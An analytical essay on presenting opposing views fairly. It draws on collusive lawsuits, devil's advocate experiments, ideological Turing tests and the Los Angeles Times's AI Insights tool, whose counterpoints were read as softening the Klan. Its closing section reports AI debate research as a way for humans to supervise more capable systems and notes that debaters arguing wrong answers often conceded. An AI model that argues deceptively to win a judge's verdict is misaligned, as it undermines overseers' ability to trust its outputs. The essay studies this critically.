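| Who started it? | A landlord asks his tenant to sue him | A pro-voucher group commissions the case against vouchers |
| Who chose the opponent's advocate? | The landlord's lawyer finds the tenant's lawyer | The group picks the writer and sets the instructions |
| What does each side want? | Both parties hope for the same ruling | Both writers hope readers will support vouchers |
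| Do the real opponents know? | The people with rival claims to the river hear of the suit late | No opponent of vouchers sees the text before publication |

Courts require the two sides in a case to have opposed interests, but the sides don't have to disagree about everything. If their interests are opposed, a judgment still counts when the defendant pleads guilty or fails to turn up. Groups may also bring test cases. Judges haven't applied the rule consistently. According to Justia's *Adverse Litigants*, several well-known constitutional decisions came from suits that friendly parties had arranged, with one side supervising and paying.

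A judge can question whether two sides are really opposed before there is any defence to assess. In January 2026 President Donald Trump sued the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, for $10 billion over his leaked tax returns. Judge Kathleen Williams raised the question in April, before the agencies' lawyers had formally appeared in the case. In an order quoted in Techdirt's *Judge Just Noticed The Obvious Problem With Trump Suing His Own IRS*, she pointed out that the president directs the agencies he was suing.

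The suit ended in a settlement that gave Trump immunity from tax audits and created a $1.776 billion fund to compensate his allies, as Fortune (2026) reported. In July Williams ruled that there was "never adverseness between the parties", according to Baptist News Global.

By these standards, a debate in which one company's model writes both sides looks staged. But courts have more reason to be strict than a chatbot's reader does, because their judgments bind people, and a staged suit can deprive someone like Moor of valuable property without a hearing. A reader can disregard a chatbot's answer or look for another. She has reason to be suspicious of the opposing case when one party controls both sides, but it would be odd to reject a good argument for that reason alone.

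### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Mill's view, read strictly, implies that an argument should help a listener more when it comes from someone who believes it, even if the words are the same. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested almost exactly this in two experiments, which she describes in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the earlier study, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands that ran from $1–$75,000 to over $525,000. Everyone favoured less than $150,000. Each participant saw scripted messages from the other three members. Two always agreed with her, and the third either agreed too or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this was the dissenter's real opinion,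 while others knew that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own and gave balanced attention to both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate read the same arguments but listed more thoughts defending the position they already held.

The later experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured the number and quality of solutions that people proposed to a management problem. Groups of four discussed the problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the dissenter's comments from a script. In one condition, the dissenter simply disagreed with the others. In the other three, the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Participants in those conditions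 knew that she privately agreed with her assigned position, knew that she privately rejected it, or did not know what she thought.

Participants who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, than those in any devil's advocate condition. The advocate's private opinion made no significant difference, even when everyone knew that she believed what the experimenter had asked her to argue. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because they can't hope to change her mind. If so, an AI debater's own leanings may matter little to a listener who knows that someone assigned it a side.

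These results only partly support Mill. Nemeth's 2018 account gives no group sizes or averages, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. The "sincere" dissenter was also following a script. The advantage came from the participants' belief that she meant what she said, and a framer could create that belief dishonestly. Because the script never varied, the experiments also can't show whether believers make stronger arguments than assigned advocates, which the looser reading of Mill depends on.

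Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested real disagreement in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, a study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone already favoured the same option, and in others a minority preferred a different one. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than the devil's advocate did. The dissenters made their own arguments, so the benefit could have come from those arguments, their evident sincerity, or both.

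A devil's advocate does seem useful compared with no dissent at all. Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of this research in 1990. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) reports that groups in past studies performed better with a devil's advocate than with expert-based methods that involve no conflict. The same was true of dialectical inquiry, in which someone also argues for a rival proposal. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) summarizes the research similarly, but adds that the person who plays devil's advocate may become less accepted in the group. An AI system could take on the role without risking anyone's standing, but the dissent would still be insincere.

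The two kinds of dissent may also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, asked people how they would divide money between two alternatives, then put them in groups of three to see which groups would keep putting money into a losing choice. Groups tended to do this less when their members had started out disagreeing and they also used a devil's advocate. A framer who can reach real opponents of vouchers might therefore do best to invite them and still ask someone else to look for what they missed.

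The Catholic Church, which gave the devil's advocate its name, has used both assigned opponents and real critics. From 1587 it appointed an official to argue against each candidate for sainthood. By Nemeth's account, it dropped the traditional post in 1983, and when it considered Mother Teresa it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church listened to him and decided his argument was irrelevant.

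### Checking the speaker instead of the text

Judges and regulators had good reason to focus on who was speaking. When an official grades political arguments, that comes close to censorship. Finding out who hired a lawyer is also much easier than judging an argument, and in *Johnson* the tenant's sworn statement was enough to establish it.

The Fairness Doctrine required coverage to reflect opposing views accurately, which is roughly a demand for faithfulness. But when the FCC set out to make its rules on personal attacks more precise and easier to enforce, it specified deadlines, scripts and offers of airtime. It set no standard for the reply itself, so Fred Cook was free to argue well or badly.

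A check on the speaker would pass the billionaire argument against vouchers if a sincere opponent made it on her own initiative, but fail the budget argument if a pro-voucher group had paid for it. It would also fail almost every opposing case written by a chatbot, regardless of quality. To judge a particular case, someone has to examine the text or ask opponents of vouchers whether they recognise their own view in it.

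## The ideological Turing test, tried on people

In Bryan Caplan's ideological Turing test, people who hold a view judge an outsider's version of it. Caplan, a libertarian, proposed it in 2011 in response to Paul Krugman, a liberal economist and newspaper columnist. Krugman had told Sophie Roell, in *Books that Inspired a Liberal Economist*, that liberals can state the conservative view coherently because they listen to it, and that conservatives can't do the same for the liberal view. Caplan doubted that liberals would win such a contest but thought the skill was worth measuring. AI developers have since borrowed the name, though the first trials tested people.

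### Caplan's chat room

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge converses with a hidden human and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart. Caplan's version, which he published on Econlib (2011), puts an ideological opponent in place of the machine:

1. Caplan joins five liberals in a chat room, all with doctorates in social science.
2. Liberal readers question the six of them for an hour.
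3. The readers vote on who isn't really a liberal.
4. Krugman does the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers asking and voting.

Whoever fools more voters wins. Even a perfect imitation would draw about 17% of the votes, because a voter who guesses at random will pick the impostor one time in six. Caplan offered to bet on himself, but Krugman never took the bet. Caplan argued that nobody gets an economics doctorate from Princeton without learning some Keynesian theory, whereas a liberal can get one without learning what libertarians think.

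Caplan also thought the results would help show who is right. He reasoned that a position is less likely to be true if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be true if nearly everyone who understands it comes to accept it. This inference is weakened by the fact that people learn their opponents' views for reasons unrelated to truth. One reader, an American Jew, replied that minorities pick up the majority's views by living among them, so he expected to pass for a Christian far more easily than his Christian friends would pass for Jews.

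Another comment pointed out that Caplan's post introducing the test had quoted Krugman without his opening words, "In my experience", which made the remark sound more sweeping than it was.

Caplan described the skill as stating opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents", but the vote in his test doesn't measure persuasiveness. In a follow-up on Econlib, he listed questions that might expose him. Some required familiarity with the left's current vocabulary. Others asked for arguments, and he might get carried away making them and forget what liberals take for granted. An impostor could therefore make an excellent case for liberalism and still lose because of a dated phrase.

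### Atheists and Christians

The law professor Ilya Somin, also a libertarian, was among the first to try, by writing as a liberal on his own blog. Most of the readers who responded thought he had failed. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he partly blamed the set-up, since readers knew he was a libertarian and were on guard.

Leah Libresco, then an atheist blogger, ran a blind version the same summer. Fifteen people answered one set of questions as atheists and another as Christians, so each set mixed sincere answers with pretended ones. Readers then rated every entry as atheist, leaning atheist, leaning Christian or Christian.

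On Patheos, Libresco reported the verdicts of 1,133 atheists on the atheist entries. The three most convincing entries, which persuaded 94%, 87% and 80% of them, all came from Christians. Two real atheists convinced only 42% and 36%. Overall, the Christian impostors were, if anything, more convincing than the real atheists. Averaging Libresco's published percentages gives about 62% for the eight impostors and 56% for the six atheists, leaving out one entrant who described himself as both atheist and Christian.

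The atheists did less well at passing as Christians. According to Patheos' *Christian Round Winners*, 93 Christians judged the other set, and the same averages were about 59% for real Christians and 49% for atheists. Libresco convinced 78% of the judges, more than any real Christian did.

Libresco concluded in *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* that she had asked the atheists boring questions with answers that were easy to guess, not that Christians understand atheists better than atheists understand Christians. The judges had also relied on poor clues. One Catholic passed as an atheist because many atheists assumed that no Christian would enjoy a particular webcomic. Caplan, who also voted, wrote on Econlib that he took any dwelling on the problem of evil as a sign of a fake, because he had rarely heard real atheists emphasize it.

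Libresco wrote stranger questions for 2012, and that year's Christian round came out differently. In Patheos' *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2012]* (2012), sincere Christians took the top three places, convincing between 85% and 88% of Christian judges. The two best atheists convinced 68% and 60%, and the next one only 38%. But one sincere Christian convinced just 21%. Libresco wondered whether this was because her Christian readers were fairly conservative. If so, the test measured how closely entrants resembled one faction of Christians.

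Sincere entrants can also choose, to some extent, how to present themselves. A commenter on Libresco's essay worried that they would write what they thought a typical Christian believes, in order to be recognised. An atheist would then only have to imitate a stereotype, which is easier than imitating an actual Christian. Libresco replied that she had told everyone to answer honestly. The commenter wasn't satisfied, because an honest person still decides which beliefs to emphasise.

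These were volunteer contests, and their numbers are rough. In 2012 each entry had its own survey, and Patheos' *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012) describes a steep fall in votes for later entries as readers got tired.

### Democrats and Republicans

A much larger trial also tested Caplan's question of whether people who hold a view can spot an impostor, but its judges read statements without questioning the writers. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports that 902 American partisans each wrote at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because". The researchers assigned the openings at random, so about half the writers were lying, and paid a bonus to writers who convinced a majority of readers. Another 746 partisans then judged 16 statements each and earned up to $4 for accuracy.

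The readers' guesses were about as accurate as coin tosses. Neither Democrats nor Republicans could tell real members of their own party from opponents pretending to be members. They were no better at judging their own side's statements than the other side's. Strong partisans wrote fakes as convincing as those of moderates.

The task may have been too easy for this result to show mutual understanding. Anyone who follows the news knows which party favours abortion rights, and 100 words without follow-up questions give an impostor few chances to make a mistake. The researchers suggest that longer statements or live questioning might have caught more impostors. A statistical model they trained on the text correctly classified statements as real or fake about 70% of the time, so the fakes did differ from the real statements in ways that human readers missed. Whether a fake passes as real therefore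 depends on who or what is judging it.

The topic or task may also matter. The researchers mention a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were poor at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the 2010 American health care law.

### Asking holders whether they agree

A simpler approach is to ask people who hold a view whether they agree with what an impostor wrote, rather than whether they can spot the impostor. Dawes, Singer and Lemons did this in 1972 with student "hawks" and "doves" on the Vietnam War, in an experiment that Caplan later described on Econlib (2013). Each group wrote some statements that a typical hawk would endorse and some that a typical dove would endorse. A second group of hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of the 40 hawk statements written by doves, but also 11 of the 40 written by hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 dove statements written by hawks and 8 of the 40 written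 by doves. Both sides rejected at least a fifth of their own side's statements, so a count of rejected imitations means little without a count of rejected genuine statements.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, used that comparison to set a pass mark. They recruited 600 writers, 100 on each side of the debates over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each writer imagined chatting with someone on their own side and wrote three reasons that person might give, then did the same for someone on the other side. This produced 3,600 short reasons, half of them imitations of the other side.

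Another 1,200 people, 200 from each side of every topic, then rated the reasons from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each person rated 60 reasons without knowing which side the writer was on. Ten people from each side of the topic rated every reason.

The main pass mark, which Brand and colleagues call the relative criterion, works like this:

1. Take the reasons that real holders gave for their own view, and average the ratings that fellow holders gave them.
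2. Round the average to the nearest whole number.
3. An imitation passes with a holder who gives it that number or higher.

They also used an absolute criterion, under which an imitation passes only if the holder answers 6 ("agree") or 7 ("strongly agree").

| Who wrote the imitation | Whom they imitated | Average for genuine reasons | Average for imitations | Passed, relative | Passed, absolute |
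|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% | 32% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% | 49% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Leave voters | Remain voters | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% | 46% |
| Remain voters | Leave voters | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% | 44% |

Brand and colleagues read these figures as evidence of high mutual understanding. They found no sign that either side of a topic was better at the relative test, and they did not find the advantage for minorities that Caplan's reader had predicted. They acknowledge that the pass rates could be seen as a surprising success or failure. The pass rate for genuine reasons would help settle this, but the article doesn't give it. Many genuine reasons would fail too, because the pass mark is near their average. On average,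 holders rated imitations below genuine reasons in all six cases, by very little for veganism and by 0.6 to 0.75 points for vaccines.

The vegans' 71% deserves the least weight. Non-vegans' average agreement with other non-vegans' reasons was 4.49, which rounded down to a pass mark of 4, "neither agree nor disagree". A vegan's imitation therefore passed whenever a non-vegan didn't object to it. If the average had been 0.02 higher, the pass mark would have been 5. Non-vegans agreed slightly more with the reasons for veganism (4.55) than with those against it. Many of them probably eat meat without having a position on it, and an agreement test needs judges who hold the view being imitated.

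The vaccine figures also look inconsistent. The paper reports pass rates of 54% and 49% for vaccine supporters under the two criteria, but the rates should be the same because an average of 5.57 rounds to 6. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

Before showing the reasons to raters, the researchers put them all into the first person and removed insults. One writer's imitation began by calling vaccine opponents "idiots" who expect to become magnetic. The raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me." The editing kept the raters from guessing who had written what, but it also made some imitations more respectful than their writers were.

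### Do people who pass think better of their opponents?

Brand and colleagues asked the writers in the veganism and Brexit groups whether their opponents had good reasons, and whether they were ignorant or immoral. Writers who passed the test judged their opponents less harshly. The size of the difference depends on the topic and the pass mark.

On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed under the absolute criterion rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the relative criterion, the figures were 58% and 56%. The large gap under the absolute criterion is probably partly due to which side passed more often. Non-vegans passed more than twice as often as vegans under that criterion, because vegans readily agree with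 arguments for veganism. If non-vegans are also less likely to call vegans immoral than vegans are to call non-vegans immoral, those who passed would look more tolerant even if imitating an opponent had nothing to do with tolerance.

Even the small differences don't show that learning the other side's reasons makes people kinder, since tolerant people may try harder at the imitation. The researchers had expected people to do better if they often read about the topic or discussed it with those who disagreed, but found no evidence that either helped. On veganism, people who did both more often were less likely to pass under the absolute criterion. This may also be due to the vegans, who probably talk about veganism more and had the harder audience.

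### Two pass marks that can disagree

An impostor passes Caplan's test if people who hold the view can't tell the impostor from one of their own. Brand and colleagues instead test whether those people endorse the imitation as much as they endorse each other's reasons, so a text can pass either test and fail the other.

Suppose a supporter of school vouchers writes two statements while posing as an opponent. Ten real opponents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7 and guess whether an opponent wrote it. The same ten also judge genuine statements by other opponents. They correctly identify six in ten of those writers as opponents, and their agreement averages 5.2, so the pass mark for agreement is 5.

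> **Statement A.** Vouchers may reduce the funding available to public schools, which educate the majority of children.
>
> **Statement B.** Billionaires want to buy our schools, and vouchers are how they'll do it. Wake up!

| | Average agreement | Think an opponent wrote it | Agreement test | Indistinguishability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 5.8 | 3 of 10 | Pass | Fail |
| Statement B | 3.5 | 8 of 10 | Fail | Pass |

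These scores are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Opponents agree with statement A, though it reads like an encyclopedia entry. They have all met someone who talks like statement B, and most don't agree with that person. Statement B is a weak man, so an opposing case can pass a test of indistinguishability and still be the kind that a fair framer wants to avoid.

The agreement test has a different weakness, because people also agree with statements that don't argue for their side. Opponents of vouchers would rate "Every child deserves a good school" close to 7, but supporters would rate it just as highly, and it isn't an argument against vouchers. A grader can catch this by collecting ratings from both sides, as Brand and colleagues did, and looking for statements that everyone accepts. The agreement test also has a practical advantage, since it still makes sense when everyone knows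 the writer doesn't hold the view, as with a chatbot.

### Typical or strongest?

Under both pass marks, a text does better if it resembles what people who hold the view already say. If most opponents of vouchers liked the billionaire argument, it would pass both despite being a bad argument. Brand and colleagues accepted this deliberately. They asked writers what the other side might say and asked raters how much they agreed, without mentioning good reasons to either group. They see open-mindedness more as knowing the range of reasons people have, good and bad, than as being able to construct the best one.

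People who prefer steelmanning think the ideological Turing test measures the wrong thing. In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Zack M. Davis says he is usually much more interested in the world than in other people's beliefs about it. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't think he should spend the time to learn. He doesn't want his critics to have to pass as him either, because that requirement could stop someone from pointing out a real flaw in his ideas. If a criticism is faulty but a repaired version would expose a weakness, he would rather repair it and learn something. He compares this to programming, where people routinely improve a colleague's suggestion and then accept it.

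In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Rob Bensinger prefers the ideological Turing test because what someone believes is a question of fact. A person who replaces an opponent's mistaken belief with a better one gets that fact wrong and makes the mistake harder to notice. Bensinger wants people to describe the substance of a view correctly and doesn't care whether they can imitate its holders' jargon. His position is closer to that of Brand and colleagues than to that of Caplan, in whose chat room using the wrong vocabulary would have counted against a participant.

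Bensinger and Davis each have an answer to the other's main complaint. Bensinger agrees that steelmen are useful for thinking up new arguments, as long as whoever builds one says openly that the subject has changed. He quotes Yudkowsky, who suggests accepting an opponent's conclusion because of a different argument and asking whether that is enough to move on. The opponent may say no, because later conclusions depend on the original argument. Davis would use the ideological Turing test when he suspects someone of persistently distorting what he said, but he thinks a discussion that needs it has already gone wrong.

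Davis's argument works best between two people who are both trying to find the truth and can correct each other. If he repairs a criticism badly, its author can tell him so. A reader who asks a chatbot for the case against vouchers has no opponent there to correct it, so she may mistake a repaired argument for one that opponents actually make. Bensinger's argument also has a limit for her. If she has to vote on vouchers next week, an accurate survey of what opponents say could leave her with several bad arguments and no idea that a better one exists.

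A commenter on Davis's post suggests steelmanning positions and using the ideological Turing test for people. The heading of a written opposing case can make clear which is meant. "Why opponents of vouchers oppose them" should be followed by the opponents' own reasons, and "The best case against vouchers" by the strongest arguments.

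## The Los Angeles Times tool that wrote opposing views

In March 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* began adding AI-written opposing cases to its opinion pieces, under the heading "Different views on the topic". Within about a day the newspaper removed one because many readers thought it defended the Ku Klux Klan. The columnist whose article it accompanied didn't read it that way, but he had a low opinion of it.

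### What the paper launched

Patrick Soon-Shiong, a medical entrepreneur who bought the Los Angeles Times in 2018, announced the feature, called Insights, in *A letter to readers* (2025). Insights appears on some of the articles that the paper labels "Voices", such as columns, editorials and reviews. At launch it placed each article on a political scale from left to right, summarised its ideas and listed other views "from a variety of sources". According to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*, the AI company Particle.news helped produce the political labels, and another, Perplexity, analysed each article's ideas. No editor or journalist checked the results before publication.

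Soon-Shiong wrote that more varied viewpoints would help readers "navigate the issues facing this nation". He had told Fox News the previous autumn that a one-sided paper becomes an echo chamber, the Associated Press reported in *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025). Critics suspected him of courting Donald Trump, since he had recently blocked the paper's endorsement of Kamala Harris. Three of its six editorial writers resigned over that decision and the other three had left by the end of March 2025, so the paper lost the people who had researched its editorials while it was automating its opposing views.

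The political labels also caused some trouble. Matt K. Lewis, a self-described Reagan Republican, was amused to be labelled "center-left" after he criticised Trump. AllSides, which advised the paper until February 2025, checked 33 labelled articles and placed more than a third of them further left than Insights had, though it sells bias ratings and has a commercial interest in finding fault with a rival system. Readers can't judge the quality of the opposing case from a label on the column.

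### The column about Anaheim

In 1924 the Klan secretly sponsored a slate of candidates in Anaheim, a small city south-east of Los Angeles, and won four of the five council seats. The California Sun's *The home of the “happiest place on earth”* describes their platform as public order and strict rules against alcohol, directed mostly at Catholics and bootleggers. Voters removed the four men in a special election in February 1925, after less than a year in office.

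Gustavo Arellano's column appeared on 25 February 2025, six days before Insights launched. Anaheim's council had not acknowledged the centenary of the vote that removed Klan members from the council. Arellano called the Klan's presence a stain on the city and argued that city leaders should remember how residents got rid of it, as a lesson in fighting tyranny and white supremacy.

The tool later added three notes to the column:

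- Local historical accounts sometimes treat the 1920s Klan as "white Protestant culture" responding to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat".
- Critics think that dwelling on the Klan distracts from Anaheim's modern identity as a diverse city, and some residents regard recent Klan rallies as isolated incidents.
- Some people in the area see no "formal proof" that the Klan was all that bad, in Futurism's paraphrase.

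Ryan Mac, a *New York Times* reporter, posted screenshots and wrote that the AI had "well, actually"-ed the KKK. On 4 March the *Los Angeles Times* removed Insights from Arellano's column but kept it on other articles.

### Did the tool defend the Klan?

The Daily Beast's *MAGA Newspaper Owner's AI Bot Defends KKK* said the tool had defended the Ku Klux Klan. CNN found "pro-KKK arguments", according to Sonja Sharp in *The Guild Eagle*, the newsletter of the Los Angeles Times union.

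Arellano disagreed in a follow-up on 7 March. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), he thought the first note merely reported that some local accounts play down the Klan, which was the point of his column. He also complained that news reports had left out the note's last four words, "minimizing its ideological threat", which the Associated Press left out again in April. He still called the phrasing "fuzzy and clumsy" and the other two notes "wildly out of context".

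The paper's managing editor, Hector Becerra, made a similar defence at a staff meeting, according to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*. He said the note "did not defend the KKK", but that people misread it because of its passive, almost backwards wording.

Arellano and Becerra are right about the wording of the first note, because "minimizing" criticises the accounts it describes. However, the note appeared under "Different views on the topic", where readers expect disagreement with the column. A sentence that agreed with Arellano therefore looked like an attack on him, and the only part that could be read as an attack was the softer picture of the Klan. This misreading came partly from the heading, and careless reporting made it worse.

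Futurism's complaint holds under either reading. Futurism accepted that the claims weren't exactly wrong, but objected that the tool gave "oxygen" to arguments that soften the Klan's image and printed no rebuttal.

### Where the opposing case went wrong

The problem started with the heading, which refers to different views on the *topic* rather than on the proposition the writer defended. Arellano's proposition was roughly that Anaheim's leaders should publicly remember the recall of 1925, but his topic was the Klan. Someone might reject the proposition because they think the council has better things to do, while someone with a "different view" of the Klan probably sees it more favorably than he does.

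The format also required an opposing view whether or not a serious one existed. *L.A. Times Insights*, the Los Angeles Times' standing description of the tool, promises different views but gives no rule for which ones qualify or when to leave the space empty. A language model instructed to supply different views will usually supply some, even when a human editor would have found no worthwhile objection and run the column without one.

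The tool attributed opposing views to "local historical accounts", "critics" and "some residents", without naming anyone who held them. These phrases resemble the "some say" that often introduces a hollow man. Real people did hold at least one of these views, though. After Klansmen turned up in Anaheim again, OC Weekly, a local paper, described people who saw the event as an anomaly and wanted isolated incidents left alone, but it did so to tell them they didn't know their own city. A tool that collects views from published articles will often find a position described only by people who reject it.

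Two of the tool's notes would fail Caplan's ideological Turing test, because readers could tell at once from the wording that an outsider wrote them. Nobody who believes that the Klan was mainly a response to social change would add that this belief minimizes the Klan's threat. In the other note, on a column by Lewis about Trump's policies, the tool wrote that limits on refugees and birthright citizenship are "framed as correcting alleged exploitation of immigration loopholes". A supporter of those limits wouldn't write "framed as" or "alleged".

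Nobody asked the people who might have had a real objection, most obviously the members of Anaheim's council, who had let the date pass, perhaps for a reason. AllSides notes that many critics thought a human editor would have prevented the mistake. An editor probably would have deleted the first note, but the column would still have lacked a good objection.

### An objection a critic could have made

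The following is an invented illustration of what a reasonable opponent of Arellano's column might have written:

> Anaheim should not forget the Klan, but the council was right to skip the anniversary. Voters here threw the Klansmen out in less than a year. Nearby Brea kept its Klan councilmen for years afterwards, yet Anaheim is the one people call "Klanaheim". A ceremony would attach that name to the city again. It would also let today's politicians look brave by condemning men who lost power in 1925, and it might suggest that racism in the city ended when they left office. Schools should teach the story, and the council should spend its time on complaints that residents have now.

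Local journalism contains most of the material for an opposing case. OC Weekly covers Brea's story and quotes Arellano contrasting that city's "stupid" voters with Anaheim's smart ones. Its article *In Defense of Klanaheim* calls the Klan story the "easy jab" that people always use against Anaheim. The article about Klansmen returning says that visiting reporters never discuss racism in Anaheim beyond the Klan. A critic might also doubt that anyone needs reminding of the Klan history, since the Los Angeles Times marked an earlier anniversary in *It's Been 70 Years Since Anaheim Booted Klan* (1994).

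This objection grants that the Klan was hateful and disputes Arellano's proposal. He can reasonably answer that the recall reflects well on Anaheim, so a city tired of the nickname should want to celebrate it. The tool's second note starts from the same worry about the city's image, but it gives only the conclusion that the history is a distraction, which leaves Arellano nothing to answer. The longer version is clearly stronger, but no councillor has seen it, so we don't know whether it is also faithful.

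The Klan column was an unusually bad match for the tool, but the tool could also write weak opposing views on ordinary subjects. When David Helvarg wrote about possible cuts to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the opposing view was that Trump's supporters "say it aligns with broader efforts to shrink government". That describes the policy without giving a reason to cut this particular agency. Lewis told the Associated Press that the counterpoints to his own column were "very fair". He may be a good judge, as a former writer for the conservative Daily Caller, but supporters of the policies he had criticised would be better placed to say whether the tool had represented their views fairly.

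### Positions that may not deserve a steelman

The Anaheim case also supports an objection to representing the other side at its best. If Insights had treated the Klan as the other side and followed that advice well, it would have produced a persuasive case for the Klan, which is worse than three weak notes. On this view, some positions shouldn't be strengthened, and some shouldn't be presented as a side at all.

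PC Gamer's *The LA Times gives mealy-mouthed AI the last word* objected that printing the AI's claims beside those of a columnist writing about immigration enforcement implied that they were equally valid. Extremists can also exploit a promise of balance. The Nation (2023) describes a Klan organiser named Burnett at Stanford University in the 1920s, who complained that lecturers had denounced the Klan in class. He argued that "fair play" required an opportunity to defend it in the same rooms. Molloy's *Spicy Autocomplete* quotes a tweet in which Soon-Shiong promised readers the perspective "from all sides", which Burnett could have cited to support his demand.

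The checks discussed so far would not exclude Burnett. He was a real, named person who apparently meant what he said, so he meets Mill's demand for sincere believers. He would presumably have recognised a well-written defence of the Klan as his own view, so it would also pass a test of faithfulness.

The reply is that a duty to argue each side well doesn't settle which positions count as sides. A framer can decide that separately, with a rule. For a newspaper, the rule might allow an opposing view only if:

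1. it disputes the article's main claim;
2. an identifiable person or group holds it;
3. it doesn't rest on treating some people as inferior, or on factual claims that the evidence has clearly refuted.

If no view qualifies, the paper prints none and tells readers so.

The first condition is almost enough in Arellano's case, because his main claim was about what the city should remember. But someone could still argue that the Klan needs less condemning if it was less hateful. The third condition excludes that argument if it depends on denying what the Klan stood for.

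The third condition is also the easiest for a framer to abuse. A supporter of school vouchers might claim that opponents consider poor parents unfit to choose a school, then exclude all opponents for treating people as inferior. America's broadcast fairness rules gave someone similar power to decide what counted as a side. If the framer publishes the rule in advance and names each view it excludes, readers can at least object. They still have to trust someone's judgement about the hard cases, which seems unavoidable, because admitting every position is also a judgement.

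A newspaper can decline to present a position as one side of a debate and still explain why people held it. A reader may well want to know how four Klansmen won an election in Anaheim, and the promise of order and sobriety is part of the answer. The first note might not have caused controversy under the heading "How local histories have described the Klan".

### Insights in 2026

The Los Angeles Times still ran Insights in October 2026. Its September column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* (2026) carries a notice that Perplexity powers the Insights content and that editorial staff neither create nor edit it.

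Mariel Garza, who resigned as editorials editor over the Harris decision, writes in *The L.A. Times' undead 'editorial board' rises to go after Prop. 40* (2026) that the Los Angeles Times had gone nearly 18 months without an editorial writer. In September 2026 it nevertheless published an unsigned editorial against a proposed tax on billionaires. Garza thought the editorial barely engaged with the other side. Supporters of the tax told her they had asked to meet the editorial board but nobody met them.

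In *A Republican governor would bring productive tension to Sacramento* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Kevin Faulconer, a former Republican mayor of San Diego, urges Californians to elect the Republican Steve Hilton as governor. Judging by this article, Insights has improved in one respect, because it now names someone who holds the opposing views, Hilton's Democratic opponent Xavier Becerra, and lists numbered sources. Becerra argues that Hilton's income-tax cuts would take money from schools, healthcare and housing. The opposing views also include the Hilton campaign's own estimate that the plan could cost the state up to $65 billion a year.

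These are serious points about Hilton's tax plan, but Faulconer's argument doesn't depend on the plan. He expects the Democratic Legislature to reject some of it. His main claim is that one-party rule lets hard questions go unasked and that a governor from the other party would force legislators to answer them. A critic could reply that California already has a check on the Legislature without a Republican governor, because Faulconer himself lists several occasions since 2020 when voters overruled the state's leaders by referendum or ballot measure. The critic could add that filling potholes in San Diego shows little about how to run a state. The tool offered neither argument, so a reader who relied on it would see a good case against Hilton's tax cuts but none against divided government.

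## AI debaters told to argue sides they would not choose

The weak notes on Arellano's column came from a format that required objections whether or not anyone serious held them. A model could also write a weak opposing case without that requirement. If it consistently favours school vouchers when asked for its own answer, it may argue worse against them than for them, even with fair instructions.

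Experiments on AI debate offer some evidence because researchers often have the same model argue both sides. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed the method in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI system decides who is right. The method is meant to help people supervise systems that know more than they do. It assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so a debater with the wrong answer should have the weaker case. That is useful when a question has a right answer, but in a debate about vouchers, a weak case might only show which side the model's training made easier to argue.

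### Debaters that concede

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read and quote from the story, but the judge couldn't see it. After three rounds of debate, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and two possible answers.

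Khan and colleagues found, though, that debaters often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. They reduced the problem by rewriting the prompts and choosing the most tempting wrong answer for each question. An earlier study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), suggests that AI systems may be bad at arguing dishonestly partly because developers train them to be helpful and honest.

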